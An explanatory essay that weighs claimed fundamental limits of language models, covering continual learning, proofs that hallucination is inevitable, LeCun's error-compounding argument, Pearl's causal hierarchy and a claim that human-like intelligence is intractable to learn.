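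Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that notes can ever be enough. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he considers a network trained to imitate a system that is still learning. That system's weights might change over millions of steps, but the imitator's weights are fixed once training ends. To reproduce the effects of those changes, the imitator would have to run the other system's learning process using only the temporary values it computes as it reads, which Byrnes considers impossible in practice. Pretraining on human text is imitation of this kind, because people's brains change as they learn.

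Byrnes proposes a test in which researchers remove linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training text, along with everything that depends on it. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in the trained model's context window and set it difficult problems that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model would have to work through all of this in a limited number of layers every time it produced a token. He argues that its own notes wouldn't help, because on the next pass it would understand them no better than the textbooks. A human student would also find the books baffling at first, but her brain would change over weeks of study.

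One commenter replied that a model could write an explanation short and clear enough for its early layers to use, leaving the later layers free for the next idea. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for writing notes that help it later. Byrnes answered that good textbooks already contain such explanations. Results on the ARC games slightly support the commenter, since GPT-6 Astra could use its own notes on unfamiliar rules. But the rules of a small game build on each other much less than the concepts of linear algebra do.

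Others reply that developers already update the weights through reinforcement learning and could keep doing so with experience from real use. They see the main obstacle as economic, because separate weights for each customer are expensive and there is little reason to pay for them when a better general model comes out every few months. This doesn't refute Byrnes's narrower claim. He says the learning in such a system would come from the software that collects data and updates the weights, not from imitation, and he leaves open whether it would work.

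### Changing the weights in use

At least one company already does a version of this. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was using reinforcement learning to update the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It trained the model on which suggestions users accepted, and released new versions several times a day. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. All users share the same weights, so Cursor avoids the cost of personal copies. It also gets a clear signal of success, which is rare in work such as therapy or negotiation.

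Learning new facts without losing old ones is harder. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a small language model new facts and then tested it on questions it could previously answer. Ordinary training reduced its score on the old questions by 89%. Training only a small set of added weights, a common way to save money, reduced it by 71%. The researchers also tried a model with a memory layer, a large table in which the model looks up only a few entries for each token. They updated only the entries that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. This model learned as much as with the other two methods, but its score on the old questions fell by only 11%.

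MIT News' *Teaching large language models to absorb new knowledge* describes SEAL, in which a model writes its own training examples from a new text and updates its weights with them. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for examples that improve its later answers. On questions about passages it could no longer see, a model trained on the passages themselves got 33.5% right, while a model using SEAL got 47%. But the SEAL model did worse on earlier passages as it learned new ones.

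Other designs keep learning while they read. Titans, from Google, adds a small memory network whose weights change whenever the input is surprising. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that Titans scored above 90% on a test of combining facts scattered through a million tokens, after training for that test. The Titans researchers then designed Hope, whose fast-updating parts pick up new information and whose slower ones are meant to retain lasting knowledge.

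They tested a related version on translating two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang. A model that learned both languages from its input alone lost much of its ability in the first when it moved on to the second. With three levels of memory, the model did almost as well as when it had learned only one language. This is some evidence against Byrnes's view that a model can't learn a body of connected material while in use, although the model learned by changing its weights, which Byrnes thinks is necessary.

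These designs are far from proven at the scale of leading models. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion, though the researchers also added the multi-speed memory to an existing model with 8 billion. Ordinary transformers were better at recalling details from short texts. If many users each need their own changing weights, the economic problem arises again.

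The evidence so far suggests that fixed weights are mainly a limit of training and cost, and that new designs can reduce forgetting. Running Byrnes's experiment in two ways could show whether there is a deeper limit. One copy of the model would only read the linear algebra textbooks, with its weights fixed, while another would also train on them and on its own attempts at the exercises. If only the second copy could go beyond the books, fixed weights would be the problem. If both failed, the cause would more likely be the need for huge amounts of data, because models learn linear algebra in ordinary pretraining, which includes many pages explaining it.

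## Proofs that some errors cannot be removed

Better training may let models learn from less text or keep learning while in use, but no training can remove a fundamental limit. Several papers claim to prove that language models have such limits. Most of the theorems are correct, but they cover much less than the papers' titles suggest.

### A wrong answer for every model

When a language model confidently states something false, people call it a hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that no training procedure can eliminate hallucinations. They use diagonalisation, the method with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. It works like this for three models and three yes-or-no questions:

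| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Right answer | no | no | yes |

The right answers are the opposite of those on the table's diagonal, so model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2 and model 3 about question 3. The table can have infinitely many rows, one for every model at every stage of its training, and each row will still contain a mistake. If questions can have more than two answers, the right answer to question 50 can be one that none of the first 50 models gives, and likewise for every other question. Each model is then wrong about every question from its own number onwards, so it makes infinitely many mistakes.

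The proof covers every computer program, whatever its design or training data. It also covers people, if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. But the right answers in the proof have nothing to do with facts about the world. Xu and colleagues choose them based on the models' outputs, so that the models fail, and count any other answer as a hallucination. One task they call prone to hallucination is listing every string of n letters made from only two different letters. For n = 20 there are over a million such strings, and few people would say that a model that stopped partway was hallucinating.

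Infinitely many errors can also be very rare. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from 21 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but people ask those questions only about once in a million times. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough good training data can bring the probability of an error arbitrarily close to zero. The amount needed may be impossibly large, because the proof assumes nothing about patterns in the answers, and the no-free-lunch theorem says that a learner can't generalise without some such assumption. Still, the paper is right that the diagonal argument doesn't explain why a real model hallucinates, since the cause is in the data or the algorithm.

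Xu and colleagues also acknowledge two exceptions. Their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult a database or another outside source, because the model then has information beyond its training examples. A model can also answer "I don't know" to any number of questions, although a model that always gave that answer would be useless.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, works out what a model must give up if it can abstain but must never be wrong. For example, suppose a checker reads computer programs and predicts whether each will print "left" or "right". It can output "I don't know" for programs that print neither, but it must always output something. A programmer can then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the checker outputs "left", the program prints "right". If the checker outputs "right" or "I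 don't know", the program prints "left". The program always prints one of the two words, and the checker never predicts it correctly. So every such checker is either wrong about some programs or abstains on some that have a definite answer.

The same holds for mathematics. No computer program can answer every statement of ordinary arithmetic while saying yes to all the provable ones and no to all the disprovable ones. This limit is fundamental, but it hasn't stopped mathematicians from proving theorems. A system can still be right every time it answers, as long as it leaves some statements unanswered.

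### Why models invent birthdays

The hallucinations people meet in practice have a more ordinary cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. The share of one-off mentions is roughly the chance that the next mention will be of someone new, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. About 20% of further birthday statements would therefore be about people whose birthdays aren't in the text. A pretrained model imitates the text, so about 20% of the birthdays it writes will also be for such people, and it has a 1-in-365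 chance of getting each of those right.

The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate on birthdays is no lower than

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of one-off facts, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the text. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million. For the 1,000 mentions above, the formula gives no useful minimum, so the popular version ("at least 20%") holds only approximately and only for large amounts of data.

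Pretraining also discourages a model from answering "unknown". If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for an unknown person, its loss on the date is 5.9. If it instead puts 90% on "unknown" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, the loss rises to 8.2 whenever the text goes on to give a date, which it usually does. The even spread reflects how little information the model has, but the reader sees only one date, picked more or less at random and written as confidently as Einstein's.

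A model whose probabilities differ from the text's, a difference measured by δ, can avoid these errors. Kalai and colleagues give the trivial example of a program that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. No training can supply a birthday that isn't in the data, and a person who had read the same text wouldn't know it either. If a model states a date anyway, that error comes from a limit of its training.

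The definition of a hallucination also matters. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the framework Kalai and Santosh Vempala used for an earlier version of the theorem, a fact is whatever the source documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then be hallucinating whenever it wrote something that wasn't in Wikipedia, even something true, such as a new mathematical proof.

Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but most tests reward guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows show how the models would score per 100 questions under different rules.

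| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it is wrong almost three times as often as GPT-5-thinking-mini. If each error loses a point, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores far higher, but a model that declined every question would score zero and beat them both. With a penalty of 3 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct, because at exactly 75% the expected gain is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

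In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This made errors rarer but cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. When the question stated that an error would lose a point, the same method raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, because they still answered too often despite being told the penalty.

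A model needs more than good calibration to abstain well. A model that is 75% sure of every answer and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are all the same, so they can't be used to decide which answers to withhold. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25%. Reducing that rate to 5% by abstaining meant withholding 52% of the model's correct answers.

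### Whether errors pile up

Yann LeCun's argument about accumulating errors concerns long answers. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that all n tokens are right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.01 and n = 100 this is 37%, and for n = 1,000 it is 0.004%. LeCun wrote in posts collected on *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* that better training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. He was still describing models that write token by token as "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

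Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its three assumptions: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

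Recovery makes the biggest difference. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a model that has gone wrong notices and corrects itself with probability r. The chance that it is on track after n steps is

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) · (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With e still at 0.01, that gives:

| Chance of recovery per step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
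|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

If a model makes errors at rate e per step and recovers from them at any rate r above zero, its chance of being right settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling towards zero. This applies to a chain of thought, where a corrected slip does no harm, but not to a finished proof, where every step has to be right. A checker can help with a proof by rejecting bad steps before they are added. Suppose the model gets 1% of steps wrong, the checker catches 99% of those errors, and the model tries again after each rejection. Then about one accepted step in 10,000 is wrong, and the chance of 100 correct steps rises from 37% to 99%.

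The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean community certified in November 2026, is a good test of the argument. A model writing its 17 million lines without any checking would need an error rate below about one in 24 million lines to have an even chance of success. Claude could work with a far higher error rate because Lean can reject a bad step.

Other refinements of the formula matter less or make long answers look less reliable. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) suggests that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, while grammar and context largely determine the rest. Concentrating the risk this way isn't enough to make long answers reliable. If 10 tokens in 100 each have a 10% error rate and the others have none, the average is still 1% and the chance of a perfect answer is 35%. It helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Earlier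 mistakes in the context can also raise the risk at each later step, as in a simple formula from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026). If the risk starts at 0.1% and grows by 5% per step, it reaches 12.5% by step 100. The formula is only an intuition, though, and the paper doesn't fit it to a real model.

A supporter of LeCun quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* gives a better reason to expect this sort of drift. The human writing that models are trained on rarely contains mistakes like theirs. In chess commentary, for example, ChatGPT might write that the queen had been captured when it hadn't. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model continues as if it were true and its output gets further from anything in its training text. The supporter thought fixing this would take a collection of models' mistakes with corrections,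 many times larger than the internet, and that nobody would ever make one.

Reinforcement learning has much the same effect on checkable tasks, because the model practises on text it wrote itself, including its mistakes. The weakness LeCun describes is therefore a real limit of training by pure imitation. People also speak one word at a time, and they would have the same problem if they could never correct themselves.

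### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. Seeing is about what usually occurs together, doing is about what would happen if someone intervened, and imagining is about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Critics of deep learning often say that training on data confines it to the first level.

Suppose a factory records a warning light and a pump every minute.

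| | Pump on | Pump off |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 45% | 5% |
| Light off | 5% | 45% |

The light may be a signal to an operator, who sets the pump to match it 90% of the time, or it may be connected to a sensor on the pump that is right 90% of the time. Both arrangements can produce exactly these records, so more records wouldn't help to tell them apart. But if someone switches the light on by hand, the pump will be running 90% of the time under the first arrangement and 50% of the time under the second.

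Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version, the causal hierarchy theorem, around 2020. It states that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions on the level above. Exceptions exist, but a causal model picked at random has zero probability of being one.

The theorem applies to any learner that has only the data, including a person. In practice, people add assumptions, such as that causes come before effects. Researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer without randomly assigning people to smoke.

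A learner that can act has an easier time. If it switches the light on ten times and the pump runs nine times, that result is about 40 times as likely under the first arrangement as under the second. Reading can help too, because a language model's training text includes many reports of experiments. The sentence "we switched the light on and the pump started" describes an intervention, even though the model only reads it. In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that models are "causal parrots" that merely repeat such causal facts. But in the same year, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents purely by imitation on an expert's experiments, and the agents could then run their own experiments and discover causal links that weren't in their training data.

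Experiments don't settle every question at the third level. Imagine a trial in which half the treated patients recover, and so do half the untreated ones. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered on their own. If a treated patient dies, the drug caused the death in the second case but not in the first. Neither a doctor nor a machine can tell from the trial which case is true, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it.

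### A claim that intelligence is too hard to learn

The boldest claim of a fundamental limit comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and collect examples of how people behave in different situations. The engineer has to find a program, no larger than a given size, that is at least slightly better than chance at behaving as a person might. Van Rooij and colleagues say they have proved that this is intractable, meaning the time required grows too fast for any realistic computer.

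Their proof is a reduction built on Shuichi Hirahara's earlier result that finding small programs to fit data is as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A fast method for the engineer's task would therefore give a fast, randomised method for every problem in NP, which almost no complexity theorist thinks is possible.

Michael Guerzhoy objected within months that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The reduction only works if a method can handle every possible pattern of situations and behaviour, including patterns designed to hide a hard problem. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and a particular case can be much easier than the general problem. For example, Sudoku on grids of any size is as hard as anything in NP, but a laptop solves newspaper puzzles in a moment.

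Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repair would need a precise definition of "human-like" to show that learning human behaviour is as hard as learning in general. It would also have to account for the built-in preferences of particular learning methods, which may happen to suit human behaviour. The current proof uses no facts about people. Every step would still hold if people were replaced with thermostats, yet nobody thinks it is intractable to learn what a thermostat does.

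The bar of "slightly better than chance" is also a problem for the claim, because language models already predict what people write far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem describes how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success at any one size doesn't refute it. That is true, but it also means the theorem doesn't establish whether the difficulty sets in below or above the human level. The intractability result is probably correct for learning arbitrary behaviour, but it is weak evidence about learning human behaviour.

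### What the data leave open

Even a perfect learner can only work with the information it has. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of someone who has three siblings and says that the first is male and the second female. No intelligence can deduce the sex of the third from this.

The essay replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. Three frames give three positions of the apple, just enough to calculate one acceleration, but they don't show the apple's distance or the time between frames, so even that acceleration has no units. For a slowly falling apple, Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by about one part in a billion, far too little to shift the image by a pixel, so the frames can't favour Einstein's. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity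 would be one hypothesis under consideration. That is possible for a learner that generates theories in order of simplicity, though it would have a huge number of others to consider too.

Sometimes the data contain the answer, but extracting it takes too much computation. A map determines the shortest route through a list of cities, and a public encryption key determines the matching secret key. The essay's claim that finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifetime of the universe is true only if a computer tries every route. Cleverer methods are far faster, and in 2006 a team including William Cook found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved that no other was shorter. Encryption has been much harder to break. So a problem can be hard in general but manageable in the cases people care about, and finding out whether it is manageable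 takes case-by-case work.

The limit on information is fundamental, but it changes whenever the learner gets more data. For example, a system that can ask about the third sibling doesn't have to deduce anything. So in science, better reasoning can't replace a measurement nobody has made, but it can help scientists choose which measurement to make next.

### Five limits and what they bind

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) bring many of these arguments together in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They list five limits that they say scaling can't overcome, and attribute them to very different kinds of causes.

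| Limit | Main cause given | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | questions no program can settle; facts with no pattern | every computer; every learner without access to the facts |
| Context compression | positions rarely seen in training; diluted attention | transformers built and trained in certain ways |
| Reasoning degradation | training that rewards likely text over valid inference | models trained only to predict text |
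| Retrieval fragility | little room for retrieved passages; noisy ranking | a model that must answer from one batch of passages |
| Multimodal misalignment | language dominating training on images and text | models trained jointly in that way |

Only the first row contains any fundamental limits. Developers have already eased the second problem by rescaling positions and training on longer texts, and the third with reinforcement learning. An agent can avoid much of the fourth by reading a few passages, discarding the useless ones and searching again. The fifth depends on how developers balance the training data, so different training could lift it. Some of these last four problems may be hard to fix, but the paper doesn't prove that every design must have them.

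Mohsin and colleagues' section on hallucination repeats the diagonal argument, but one proof contains a mistake. To show that every model fails infinitely often, they choose which model to contradict on question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the construction guarantees only one error per model. The conclusion is still true, because Xu and colleagues prove it correctly.

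They also prove that a finite model can't store unlimited arbitrary facts. This is correct, and equally true of a brain or a library. How soon the limit matters depends on how much a model can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so a trillion-weight model would have room for more than 200 billion birthdays, not counting the names, and only eight billion people are alive today. The model gets their birthdays wrong because hardly any of them are in its training text, so using a search engine or asking the person would help more than adding weights.
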